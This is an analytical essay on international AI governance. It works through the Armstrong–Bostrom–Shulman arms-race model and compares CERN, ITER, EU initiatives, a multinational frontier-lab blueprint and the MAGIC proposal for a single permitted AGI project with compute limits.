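In the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2013 essay *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, Brian Tomasik expected governments to take over AI development eventually. He thought the US military would at some point confiscate the work from Google or Facebook, unless the military was already secretly ahead of them. He therefore looked for ways to reduce hostility between states, such as a stronger United Nations, better verification, more trade and less nationalism. He thought the best hope might be a world government with a monopoly on military development, because it would have no rivals to race against.

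Tomasik didn't propose a joint laboratory, and he acknowledged that arms control had a poor record. He quoted Ted Greenwood, who concluded in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped the United States from developing a technology that it wanted and was able to develop in time. This is discouraging for bans, but less so for a joint project, which offers its members the technology. However, a project that also required members to give up their national programmes would need the kind of restraint that Greenwood never found.

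A friend warned Tomasik that talking about an arms race might start one. Tomasik took the worry seriously but thought early discussion was worth the risk, because governments that considered the problem decades ahead would have time to negotiate without falling far behind. Geist (2016), in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, argued that AI research had long been tied to defence and that a military race was well under way, so governments should manage it rather than try to prevent it.

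In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. The principle leaves open who would control the machine. Bostrom also argued that competing teams could not share insights about keeping AI under control. Tomasik replied, in a later revision of his essay, that they could not share insights about making AI more powerful either, so competition might slow progress as well as make it less safe. He wasn't sure which effect was larger. Conversely, researchers in a joint laboratory who meet every day to discuss safety will also pick up ideas for making AI more capable.

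Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book, asked its members whether a plausible amount of effort could avert a race. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 28*, the instalment on collaboration, one reader answered that the only hope was to start early and make the partners' work "inextricably intertwined", so that none could gain dominance by cheating during development. Partners could try this by dividing the work so that no country could finish it alone. That would protect them until the model existed, but then any partner who copied its weights could leave the project.

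### How the race model works

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how competition could lead AI teams to cut corners on safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

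Once a team has won, only its own safety level, *s*, affects the outcome. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and chooses a safety level of 0.6, which gives it a score of 0.2 (capability minus safety). A weaker team with a capability of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.2 scores 0.3, so it wins, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

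When *µ* is small, the teams differ little in skill and cutting corners decides the race. When *µ* is large, skill usually decides it.

The model also includes enmity, *e*, which measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. A team therefore doesn't care who wins if enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1.

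Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. They do this under three assumptions about what the teams know.

Suppose first that two teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, and both choose safety *s*. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, which costs it *ε*/2. Neither team wants to change course when the gain equals the cost:

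*se*/*µ* = 1/2, so *s* = *µ*/(2*e*).

When *µ* and *e* are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the formula gives a number above 1, the teams take complete precautions. For *n* teams, *n* replaces the 2 in the formula, so teams are less careful when there are more of them.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, two teams choose a safety level of *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), again up to a maximum of 1. The weakest teams cut the most corners because they need to in order to compete. With *µ* and *e* at 1, the stronger of the two teams has an average capability of 2/3. Its safety level is half its capability, or 1/3 on average, so the chance of disaster is about 67%.

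If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of *s* = *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team and *e* is enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of only 0.3. If it were any more careful, the second team could win by taking almost no precautions, and would do so because it considers losing as bad as a disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the same leader could raise its safety level to 0.6. With *µ* and *e* at 1, the average lead is 1/3, so the chance of disaster is again 67%.

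The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 33% | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 42% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowing more about the teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two bitter rivals and *µ* at 2, the risk is zero if the teams know nothing, 33% if each knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both. A team takes more risks if it learns that it is weak, or that it leads with a rival close behind. The risk in this model is always lowest when the teams know nothing, but more information doesn't always raise it. When enmity is 0.5 and *µ* is 1, the risk is lower if the teams know each other's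 capabilities than if each knows only its own.

Nobody has measured *µ* or *e*, so these percentages aren't forecasts. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *AI Arms Race* suggested that teams might have to take some precautions just to make an AI that works well in the real world. Another wanted to add a government regulator to the model. The model also assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough. If no one knows how to make an AI completely safe, slowing down will not eliminate the risk.

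### A joint project inside the model

Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams into joint projects, partly to reduce enmity and partly to reduce the number of teams. Both effects are large. With *µ* at 2 and enmity at 1, merging five teams into two lowers the risk of disaster from 67% to 42% when every team's capability is known, and from 60% to zero when none is known. If all the teams merge, the one remaining team has no reason to hurry, so it takes complete precautions and there is no disaster.

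A partial merger can sometimes raise the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5 and skill matters a great deal (*µ* = 5), going from five teams to two raises the risk from 1.3% to 3%. Only weak teams skimp on safety here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. However, merged teams gain no extra capability in the model. A real coalition that pooled its best researchers might gain a longer lead, which would let it be more careful.

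The model's larger omission is that nobody can defect from a merger. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a member that secretly keeps its own team, but the outcome follows from their rules. Suppose a world project believes it is alone and takes complete precautions, while one member runs a secret team. Both have capabilities between 0 and 1, which neither knows, and the member's enmity towards the project is 1. The secret team does best with a safety level of about 0.82. It then wins two times out of three, and the overall chance of disaster is about 12%.

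If the project discovers the secret team but can't stop it, the two are in an open race. Both lower their safety to 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises to 50%. A false alarm creates the same risk, because a project that wrongly believes it has a secret rival will also lower its safety to 0.5. Detection therefore has to be accurate, and the members need a way to shut down any secret team they find.

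Lower enmity makes cheating less dangerous but doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. If the member's enmity is 0.5, its secret team takes complete precautions, so the secret race adds no risk of disaster. The member still gains by running the team, because it gets an even chance of winning outright and loses nothing if it fails. It gains at any enmity above zero, because secret teams cost nothing in this model and nobody punishes them. Sharing the benefits generously would help a joint project, but the project would also need penalties for cheating.

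Inspectors who visit every laboratory will also learn how capable each country is, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, spreading this knowledge can increase the danger. But they also note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Ideally, the partners would want inspectors to rule out secret programmes without revealing how close each country was to AGI.

### What the authors left undesigned

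The authors disagreed about who should take part, where they discussed it at all. Shulman and Armstrong wanted to share the benefits among all powers, Goertzel looked to the most powerful governments, and McGinnis trusted the United States and other advanced industrial nations more than other countries. None of them wrote an admission rule or said what members should do about a capable state that refused to join. This is a serious gap because, by Dewey's arithmetic, the risk from outsiders continues however careful the members are.

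Voting received even less attention. Goertzel wanted a democratic process but didn't say whether votes should be allocated by population, by money or equally among states. That choice would matter more for his AI nanny than for most institutions, because its designers would give it a strong inhibition against changing its goals. He imagined a reader asking what would happen if someone spotted a fatal flaw soon after the nanny was switched on, and answered only "Oops."

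Only McGinnis said where the money would come from, but he was describing an American grant programme. The others hardly discussed free-riding by states that wanted AGI's benefits without helping to pay for it. This problem was easier to overlook when universities could afford AI research. At today's costs, a joint project would need a formula for dividing them and a penalty for members that stopped paying.

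Shulman and Armstrong explained why detection had to be intrusive and early, but not who would inspect, what inspectors would count or how many months' warning would be needed. They said inspectors would have to monitor computers as well as scientists. In 2011 that could have meant searching every university and office building, whereas frontier training now takes place in very large data centres that use a lot of electricity.

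## CERN and the shared laboratories modelled on it

Early writers on joint AGI projects mostly left open who would pay, who would vote and who could join. Twelve European states settled all three questions for particle physics when they founded CERN in the mid-1950s. According to Chatham House, designers of later organisations in molecular biology and astronomy used CERN as a model. It is therefore natural to try the same for AI, although CERN owes much of its success to features of particle physics that AI doesn't share.

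### Why CERN's members pay and don't cheat

CERN's members pay according to their gross domestic product, as *Technological Learning and Innovation Gestation Lags at the Frontier of Science* (2019) explains. A country that produces a fifth of the members' combined output pays about a fifth of the budget. With this formula, the members avoid negotiating contributions every year, when each would have a reason to understate how much it could pay.

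CERN's discoveries are a public good, since anyone can read the papers. A state that stayed out would mainly lose business. Members expect their firms to win contracts in proportion to what the country pays in. CERN worked with more than 4,200 firms between 1995 and 2015, and many of the contracts required new technology, for instance in superconductivity and fast electronics. In the earlier example of ten states, each got back only 0.3 billion from the billion it paid, so it did better to keep its money. If contracts and training open only to members were worth another 0.8 billion to each state, it would get back 1.1 billion and so gain by paying, whatever the others did.

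CERN also lets outsiders benefit. Its experiments involve more than 17,500 people from about 1,500 institutes worldwide, many of them in non-member countries. An extra physicist analysing collisions takes nothing away from the others, and the visiting institutes help build and run the detectors.

Defection is a small problem for a different reason. The CERN Convention, which *Towards the European strategy for particle physics* quotes, limits the laboratory to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", excludes military work and requires CERN to publish its results. A government would find little worth stealing, because it could read the findings in a journal. It would also struggle to continue the work alone, because a member that left would have to leave behind the main accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, which cost more than 4 billion Swiss francs to build.

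CERN's founders thought Europe needed a grasp of atomic technology to recover economically and stay independent, according to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*. But they never asked each other to give up national programmes. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, while the founders were still negotiating the convention, and France tested one in 1960. CERN therefore offers no evidence on whether states would close their own laboratories in favour of a shared one, which the most ambitious AI proposals would require.

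A frontier AI laboratory would lack most of CERN's protections. Its product has immediate military and commercial uses, a departing member could take a copy of the weights, and private firms already own bigger computers than the members are likely to build soon. CERN Courier adds that CERN's founders were mostly Western Europeans from one discipline, including Nobel laureates who could win over diplomats. A new global institute would have to span many more countries and cultures, overcome technological nationalism and avoid capture by multinational companies.

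Even with these advantages, the founders needed almost four and a half years to get from the French physicist Louis de Broglie's proposal for a multinational laboratory in December 1949 to the end of ratification, according to Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look*.

### The price of national work shares at ITER

CERN's members pay for its accelerators largely in cash. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, relies much more on contributions in kind. The European Union bears about 45% of the construction cost, and the other six partners (China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States) bear about 9% each. Together, the partners provide roughly nine tenths of the total as finished components.

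Governments like the arrangement because they can spend the money at home. Their firms learn to make fusion components, and every partner may use the knowledge the project produces. For the same reason, several partners wanted to make the same parts. Six of them produced superconducting cable for one set of magnets, and Europe and South Korea divided the nine sectors of the vacuum vessel between them. Each producer needed its own factory and tests, and parts from different continents had to fit together.

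Work shares make one kind of free-riding harder, because the machine will be missing a part if a partner delivers nothing. But a partner that delivers late delays everyone while bearing only part of the cost, and the central organisation can't easily give the job to somebody else. If each of the seven partners has a 90% chance of delivering on time, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that all seven deliver on time is only about 48%.

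In 2006 the ITER partners expected to start the reactor around 2016. Their 2024 plan has research starting in 2034, and the estimated cost has risen from about €5 billion to more than €20 billion. Dividing the work among the partners explains only part of the delay and added cost, since nobody had built such a machine before.

An AI laboratory has less need for contributions in kind because it can buy standard chips. Its members might still contribute ageing supercomputers and overstate their value, or each insist on hosting a data centre. Fusion research can survive an eighteen-year delay, but an AI laboratory that started two years late would probably train models that its competitors had already surpassed.

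### Several laboratories under one name

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for laboratories with quite different purposes, as Sastry and colleagues pointed out. A comment written with the help of an AI model, posted under the essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, cites the Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, which counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label. The opportunities for cheating depend heavily on the kind of laboratory governments have in mind.

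| What the laboratory does | How a state could free-ride | What a state could gain by defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Lends computing power to researchers | Hardly at all, because the laboratory can refuse outsiders | Little, beyond using its allotted time for secret work |
| Applies AI to medicine, energy and other public purposes | By using published results without paying | Little, unless the results have military uses |
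| Studies safety | By using published results without paying | A chance to copy the models that firms lend to the laboratory |
| Trains frontier models | By waiting for the laboratory to release them | Weights and methods for its own national programme |

RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) also finds that descriptions of the laboratory overlap and compete, with no agreement on its form, function or purpose. It sorts them into five concepts and proposes using Porter's five forces to judge which would be most valuable and what coordination each would need. Companies use this checklist to decide whether a market is worth entering, considering competition from existing rivals, the threat of new entrants and substitutes, and the bargaining power of suppliers and buyers.

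A European laboratory that trains frontier models can illustrate the method, though the scoring here is not RAND's. It would compete with some of the world's richest companies. Buyers could subscribe to an American model instead, and free models with published weights would be a ready substitute. The cost of entry would deter most newcomers but also burden the laboratory. Suppliers would have great power over it. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list each have 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide.

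A safety laboratory looks better on this checklist, because frontier firms could use its results and would have less reason to treat it as a rival. But it would depend heavily on those firms for models to study, and Ho and colleagues warn that their AI Safety Project could struggle to get enough access. It might also draw safety researchers away from the frontier firms, where they could be more useful. Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research*, nevertheless concludes that an international body is better suited to research on AI risks than a national one, and draws lessons for its design from CERN and the UN's climate science panel.

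Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has also said the world would at some point need "a CERN for AGI" to coordinate safety research internationally. He has separately called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Brundage goes much further in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, proposing to merge frontier AI efforts into a single secure and transparent project.

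The Frontier AI Collaborative proposed by Ho and colleagues is meant instead to get advanced AI to countries that can't afford to develop it. They compare it to Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines in bulk for poorer countries. Governments, firms and development programmes would pool their money, then either buy access to existing models or develop new ones suited to local languages and needs. Ho and colleagues doubt that access alone would achieve much, because many of these countries lack the education, infrastructure and local businesses to make use of it.

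The Collaborative could also reduce the pressure to race by sharing its models with states that hold back. In the assurance game described earlier, a state that holds back while its rival races gets 0, and gets 1 if it races too. If access to the models raised that 0 to 1, the state would never do worse by holding back than by racing. However, Ho and colleagues point out that models powerful enough to protect a state in this way would also be dangerous in the wrong hands, and that it would be harder to stop them spreading if more countries had them.

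### The Centre for Future Generations' plan

*Building CERN for AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), sets out one of the more detailed designs. It appeared about a week after OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, their American data-centre venture, in January 2025. The proposed institution would study how to make general-purpose AI trustworthy, train large models, apply them to problems such as cybersecurity and electricity grids, and develop hardware. At least a quarter of its computing and staff budget would go to basic research, because CFG fears that the pursuit of quick results would otherwise crowd it out.

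CFG's *EU needs a CERN moment* estimates that the institution would need €30–35 billion over its first three years, about a third of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research fund. The EU, the member countries and private partners would provide most of it. The institution would raise additional money by licensing technology and renting out spare computing capacity. If the EU's states paid the whole sum in proportion to their economic output, as at CERN, Germany would owe roughly €8 billion.

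CFG recommends setting up the project as a Joint Undertaking, a legal form that the EU's treaties already allow. The EU can create such a body to run a research programme with other partners, and it already owns shared supercomputers through one called EuroHPC. This would avoid the years that CERN's founders spent on a new treaty. But it would also make the project primarily an EU institution, which may suit Britain or Canada less well than a treaty among equals.

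The founding members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, along with trusted research partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join later in lower tiers of membership, without access to sensitive technology. A board of member representatives would have the final say. Two independent expert boards would advise it publicly, one on whether the work still served the institution's mission and the other on scaling up and deploying models. Governments would find public warnings awkward to ignore, but if they were eager to release a model they could still overrule the experts.

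CFG divides the research into two tracks. Programme directors on the first track would give grants to universities and companies across Europe, much as the US defence research agency DARPA does. CFG accepts that most of these programmes might fail, provided the few successes were large enough. In-house teams on the second track would work on large models and anything with military potential, usually in secure buildings with few outside partners.

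Dividing the work into two tracks helps to prevent both free-riding and defection. Grants spread over many countries give each a return on its money, as CERN's contracts do, while secrecy on the second track gives disloyal members less to steal. But a member could pay for years towards a model that its own scientists weren't allowed to examine, and it would accept that only if it trusted the few people with access.

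### What the EU has actually set up

In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN" (quoted in CFG's *CERN for AI*). The EU has since launched several schemes, but none is a European CERN for AI.

Most of the money is for computing. CFG's *Strengthening AI trustworthiness* describes the EU's InvestAI, which is meant to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large AI data centres called "gigafactories". The smaller AI Factories help start-ups and academics. In early 2025 CFG reported that the maximum computing investment in one of them was €400 million, enough for about 5,000 of the best chips, while private firms were building clusters of more than 100,000.

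The initiative closest to von der Leyen's idea is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. Companies and foundations pledge software, data, computing time or money to researchers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*. Nvidia, Google DeepMind and the French AI firm Mistral were among the first to sign up. Each donor chooses what to give, so the scheme has nothing like CERN's formula for dividing costs. CERN itself has joined with Mistral to build what the Commission describes as the largest foundation model in physics. CFG's *Raise the bar* urges the EU to use RAISE to build general-purpose models too, because these increasingly outperform specialised ones.

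The EU has also begun to support a large general model. In June 2026 the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, as the winner of its Frontier AI Grand Challenge (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). The challenge called for a model with more than 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). EUROPA's will cover all 24 official EU languages, and anyone will be able to use it. The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year, according to aicentral's *Sovereign Compute*. For Jupiter, the German machine in that network, 2.5% of its 24,000 AI chips would be 600. EUROPA's share of the whole network is larger, but still tiny compared with a leading private cluster.

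European countries have agreed to create the European Future AI Lab, a public-private venture to work on frontier models, with more than €1 billion in initial funding and a planned start in the second quarter of 2027 (Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*). This is joint development in the full sense, but the initial funding is only about a thirtieth of what CFG thinks a serious attempt would cost over three years.

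European officials know that Europe is far behind in advanced AI. In July 2026 the Commission's AI Office published the conclusions of a forum of more than 100 experts. Agenda Digitale's *Intelligenza artificiale, la via per la sovranità secondo l'AI Office* reports that the EU has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 15% of world economic output. European frontier developers earn about 1% as much as their American counterparts. The experts called the next one to two years decisive, although Agenda Digitale's *Frontier AI in UE, la strada per la sovranità* notes that their conclusions are not a formal Commission position. In November an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months left to catch up (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). CERN's founders took longer than either of these periods to reach a ratified treaty.

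The forum defined sovereignty as being able to get frontier models from anywhere, choose between suppliers, audit how the models operate in Europe and keep some of the economic value. Under this definition, Europe doesn't have to build everything itself, and several dependable foreign suppliers could serve it better than one mediocre laboratory of its own.

### Joint development without the superpowers

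*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that buying from several suppliers is not enough and that "bridge powers" should train frontier models together. These are countries with real strengths in AI that are too small to stay at the frontier alone. If they use American or Chinese systems, the supplier can restrict access, copy their data or charge more. If they avoid such systems, their economies and armies may fall behind. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar strategy for middle powers such as Canada, Japan and Britain, modelled on Airbus, Europe's jointly owned aircraft maker.

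The economic argument for sharing a model is that training it is a large fixed cost, paid once however many people use it. Ten countries that split this cost equally would each pay a tenth. The cost of running the model rises with use, and each country could cover its own. Abecassis and colleagues suggest a few core sites, with members contributing money, computing power, data or staff. Licences to use the model could depend on how much each member had contributed.

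Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from $0.48 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. They assume it grows 2.4 times a year, the average for the largest models from 2016 to 2024. They assume the cost of the leading cluster of chips grows 1.9 times a year, which takes it from $3 billion to $20.6 billion over the same period. These figures leave out salaries, failed experiments and the several other runs that a leading company may carry out in the same year. They also repeat a warning from the research group Epoch AI that the method has significant limitations. They don't set an overall budget, but expect the infrastructure to cost tens of billions of dollars.

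| Project | Money | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Large Hadron Collider | More than 4 billion Swiss francs | Construction |
| European Future AI Lab | More than €1 billion | Initial funding |
| CFG's plan | €30–35 billion | First three years |
| Leading training run in 2028, as Abecassis and colleagues project it | $6.6 billion | Hardware and electricity for one run |
| Leading cluster in 2028, as Abecassis and colleagues project it | $20.6 billion | Chips, servers and networking |
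| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in 2026 | $720–740 billion | Planned capital spending for one year |

The four American companies plan to invest about $2 billion a day. At an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro, they would spend an amount equal to CFG's three-year budget in under three weeks, and to the initial funding of the European Future AI Lab in little more than half a day. Some of the companies' data centre capacity serves ordinary customers, but even allowing for that, a joint laboratory can't match the leaders by buying more chips.

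Abecassis and colleagues accept this and hope that better ideas can make up the difference. They point to Mistral and the Chinese firm DeepSeek, which came close to the frontier with less money. But both learned from work richer companies had already done, and it is easier to follow closely than to overtake. Abecassis and colleagues cite Epoch AI data showing that in October 2025 known clusters held the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries. If Europe's five planned gigafactories each get their 100,000 chips by 2027, together they will have roughly half as many as America's known clusters had in 2025.

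They are also optimistic about recruitment. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, they say, 87 either work outside the United States and China or come from another country. That count would include a Canadian who has spent twenty years in California and may not want to leave. A better measure would be how many have recently left the United States or China to work elsewhere, and for what salary.

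The plan also lacks two of CERN's defences. CERN can return much of its members' money to their industries as contracts, whereas a large part of an AI laboratory's budget would pay for chips designed by American firms. The US government could also block the sale of those chips, as it has with China, so the partnership would still depend on one of the superpowers it wanted independence from. CERN also excludes military work, whereas Abecassis and colleagues list stronger armed forces among the plan's benefits. Each member would have a reason to copy a model with military uses, and to wonder whether other members had already done so.

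### Who benefits when the laboratory publishes

For now, the middle powers are the free-riders. American and Chinese firms pay for training, and some publish their models' weights for anyone to use. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the best open models trail the closed ones by more than six months overall, and by only three months in some capabilities. A middle power's finance minister could reasonably ask why the country should spend billions to avoid a delay of a few months.

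Waiting also saves money. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continued, a model that cost $6.6 billion to train in 2028 would cost about $0.7 billion to match in 2030. A state that could manage with older technology in the meantime could let a coalition pay the full price, then train an equivalent model for about a tenth as much.

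Abecassis and colleagues reply that open models may not stay available. Licences can forbid some uses, and Meta's Llama models already exclude most military ones. As models become more dangerous, governments may stop firms from releasing them at all. Abecassis and colleagues also think countries using weaker models would lose a little productivity every year. Their best argument is that training frontier models is insurance against the supply stopping, because a country that had never trained one couldn't quickly learn how. But a much cheaper laboratory might preserve most of those skills without trying to reach the frontier.

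If the joint laboratory published its own weights, outsiders would benefit too. European taxpayers will pay for EUROPA's model, and a company in Texas or Shenzhen will be able to use it on the same terms as one in Milan. The leading American firms would gain little from a model weaker than their own, but they could gain more from any new training methods in the accompanying papers, while keeping their own methods secret. Smaller firms and states that had refused to join would benefit most, so publishing would remove much of the reason to join.

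Abecassis and colleagues let the founding members decide whether to license their models, run them centrally or release them openly, but assume licensing for illustration. Licensing would make the model a club good, but only as long as the weights stayed secret. CERN avoids this problem by publishing its results, but an AI laboratory that published everything would do part of the work for any state with a covert programme.

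Safety research is the exception. If an American or Chinese firm adopts a European method for keeping AI under control, Europe is safer too, even if the firm paid nothing, so the members should want as many free-riders as possible. They would still have trouble raising the money, but safety research costs less than frontier training, and a few rich countries could fund it without waiting for the rest.

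### Laboratory or inspectorate

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that governments are pursuing the wrong institution, because AI safety mainly lacks enforcement and political will, which more research won't supply. Governments might fund a CERN for AI in the form of a new laboratory trying to catch up, but according to the essay this would do little for safety. The most helpful version would be a pause in which the leading companies merge their work, but the essay calls this unrealistic because their chief executives would never agree to it.

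The essay instead recommends an international treaty that sets "red lines" no developer may cross, followed by a body like the IAEA to check compliance. It notes that such a treaty would already have some support, because the heads of the three leading AI companies have all called for international oversight. States founded the IAEA in 1957, eleven years before they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, contrary to the essay's claim that nuclear control also began with rules and added inspectors later. The treaty did greatly expand what the agency inspected, so the two developed more together than in sequence.

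Others reply that a laboratory and an inspectorate would support each other. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes an agency that would let a country accumulate large numbers of AI chips only if it made a verifiable commitment to safe practices. All frontier training would take place in one international facility, which would share its models under the agency's supervision. The inspectors would protect the laboratory from secret competitors, and countries would get access to its models as a reward for accepting inspection. An inspectorate alone would mostly impose burdens, so it would be harder to persuade a government that isn't afraid of AI to accept one.

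This reply works only if the laboratory offers its members something they can't get elsewhere. It would suit a plan like MAGIC, which permits one project and bans the rest, but it doesn't help the European Future AI Lab, whose models will compete with others that countries can already buy. The essay, for its part, concedes that a credible offer of a pause combined with joint development would deserve support.

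The objection is weaker as an argument against a European laboratory. Many of the laboratory's supporters want it for economic or strategic reasons, and might not spend the same money on a treaty if the laboratory fell through. A few hundred inspectors would also cost far less than €30 billion. The laboratory and a treaty compete mainly for ministers' attention and for the few experts who understand both AI and diplomacy. That competition matters if ministers come to believe that they have dealt with the risk by funding a laboratory.

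## MAGIC: one permitted project and a ban on all others

In the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, member states would develop advanced AI in a shared laboratory and forbid anyone else in their territory to develop it. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed the idea in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, published in October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit.

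Hausenloy and colleagues thought that testing finished models, as other proposals did, would come too late, because an AI system might become dangerous during training. Governments regulate biological weapons before anyone makes one. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted supervisors to watch every advanced training run and stop it at signs of danger, and concluded that this would require a single facility and a ban on work outside it.

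The monopoly in the MAGIC proposal is also meant to prevent racing. Safer designs will probably be less capable at first, so they will lose to riskier ones in an open market. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, a lone team takes complete precautions because it has no competitors.

### The four features

Only MAGIC could train models above a set amount of computing power. Signatories would order cloud-computing companies, which rent chips to most AI developers, to block larger training runs. Hausenloy and colleagues say this would need no new domestic monitoring, because these companies already track how much computing their customers use. Later, the members would also keep a directory of advanced chips and restrict their export. The paper cites compute researcher Lennart Heim's estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, and perhaps only 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading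 model.

MAGIC would also put safety before speed. Its researchers would first try to build models that were as capable as GPT-4, the most capable model at the time, and that they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly make the models more powerful, and if not, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence yet that such designs will work.

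For security, the laboratory would keep its computers off the internet and divide its scientists into groups that knew only their own part of the work. It would check their backgrounds and monitor how they lived. Anyone who revealed secrets could go to prison, and departing staff could not join a similar project. The site would be in a neutral country, such as Singapore.

Finally, MAGIC would be collective. The United States and China might start it, but every country could join and share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the benefits to be scientific discoveries at first, perhaps including medical treatments, and later the profits from general-purpose AI. They don't say how members would divide the costs or the votes. Most members would accept the ban without seeing the most sensitive research, because admitting more countries to the laboratory would make it less secure.

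### Where "advanced" begins

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP, or a trillion trillion arithmetic operations, for training one model. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) adds a second, lower limit, above which a developer must convince a regulator certified by MAGIC that its model is safe. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets that lower limit at 10^21 FLOP. The last column below estimates how many Nvidia H100 chips could do this much training in a month, assuming 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip.

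| Computation used in training | Who may train the model | H100 chips needed for a month |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^21 FLOP | Anyone | Less than one |
| 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP | Developers that show a regulator their model is safe | 1 to 1,000 |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | MAGIC alone | More than 1,000 |

The limit on computation separates narrow AI from general AI only indirectly. Software for reading medical scans or detecting fraud stays legal because it usually needs far less computation than a general model. But a very large weather model would break the ban even if it could only forecast the weather, while a small general model would be legal. To cover small general models, Miotti's draft treaty also bans human-level AI, however little computation it takes. Inspectors would then have to judge what a model can do, which is much harder than adding up its computation.

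The draft treaty also has a loophole because it counts only operations on 32-bit numbers, and developers now do most of their training with shorter ones. Read literally, it would leave most frontier training uncounted.

Too high a limit could let somebody build AGI legally outside MAGIC, while too low a limit would block harmless work. (*Taking control* mistakenly swaps these two effects.) In 2023 a limit of 10^24 FLOP was close to the training compute of the models people were using, and Miotti describes it as around the size of ChatGPT. With chips rented at $2 an hour each, a training run of that size would cost about $1.4 million, whereas Abecassis and colleagues put the cost of the leading run of 2025 at $480 million. The draft treaty bans possessing and using larger models as well as developing them, so signing it today would mean withdrawing models that many businesses rely on.

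The draft treaty contains no exemption for MAGIC, although *Taking control* says there should be one. The treaty asks states to negotiate the creation of an agency that would study powerful AI and could lift the limit once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. An exemption would be awkward to defend because any danger in crossing the limit would apply to MAGIC too, and if crossing it is safe, governments will want to do so for their own important projects. Supporters could reply that the danger depends partly on haste, and that MAGIC would have no reason to hurry.

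The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes a clearer rule. Only an international laboratory could develop very high-risk AI, and nobody, including the laboratory, could develop AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safeguards existed. But somebody would have to classify a model before anyone built it.

### A state that never signs

As in the 1946 plan for atomic energy, any project a member ran outside the shared institution would be a violation. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, so a country that refused to sign could train a frontier model without violating it.

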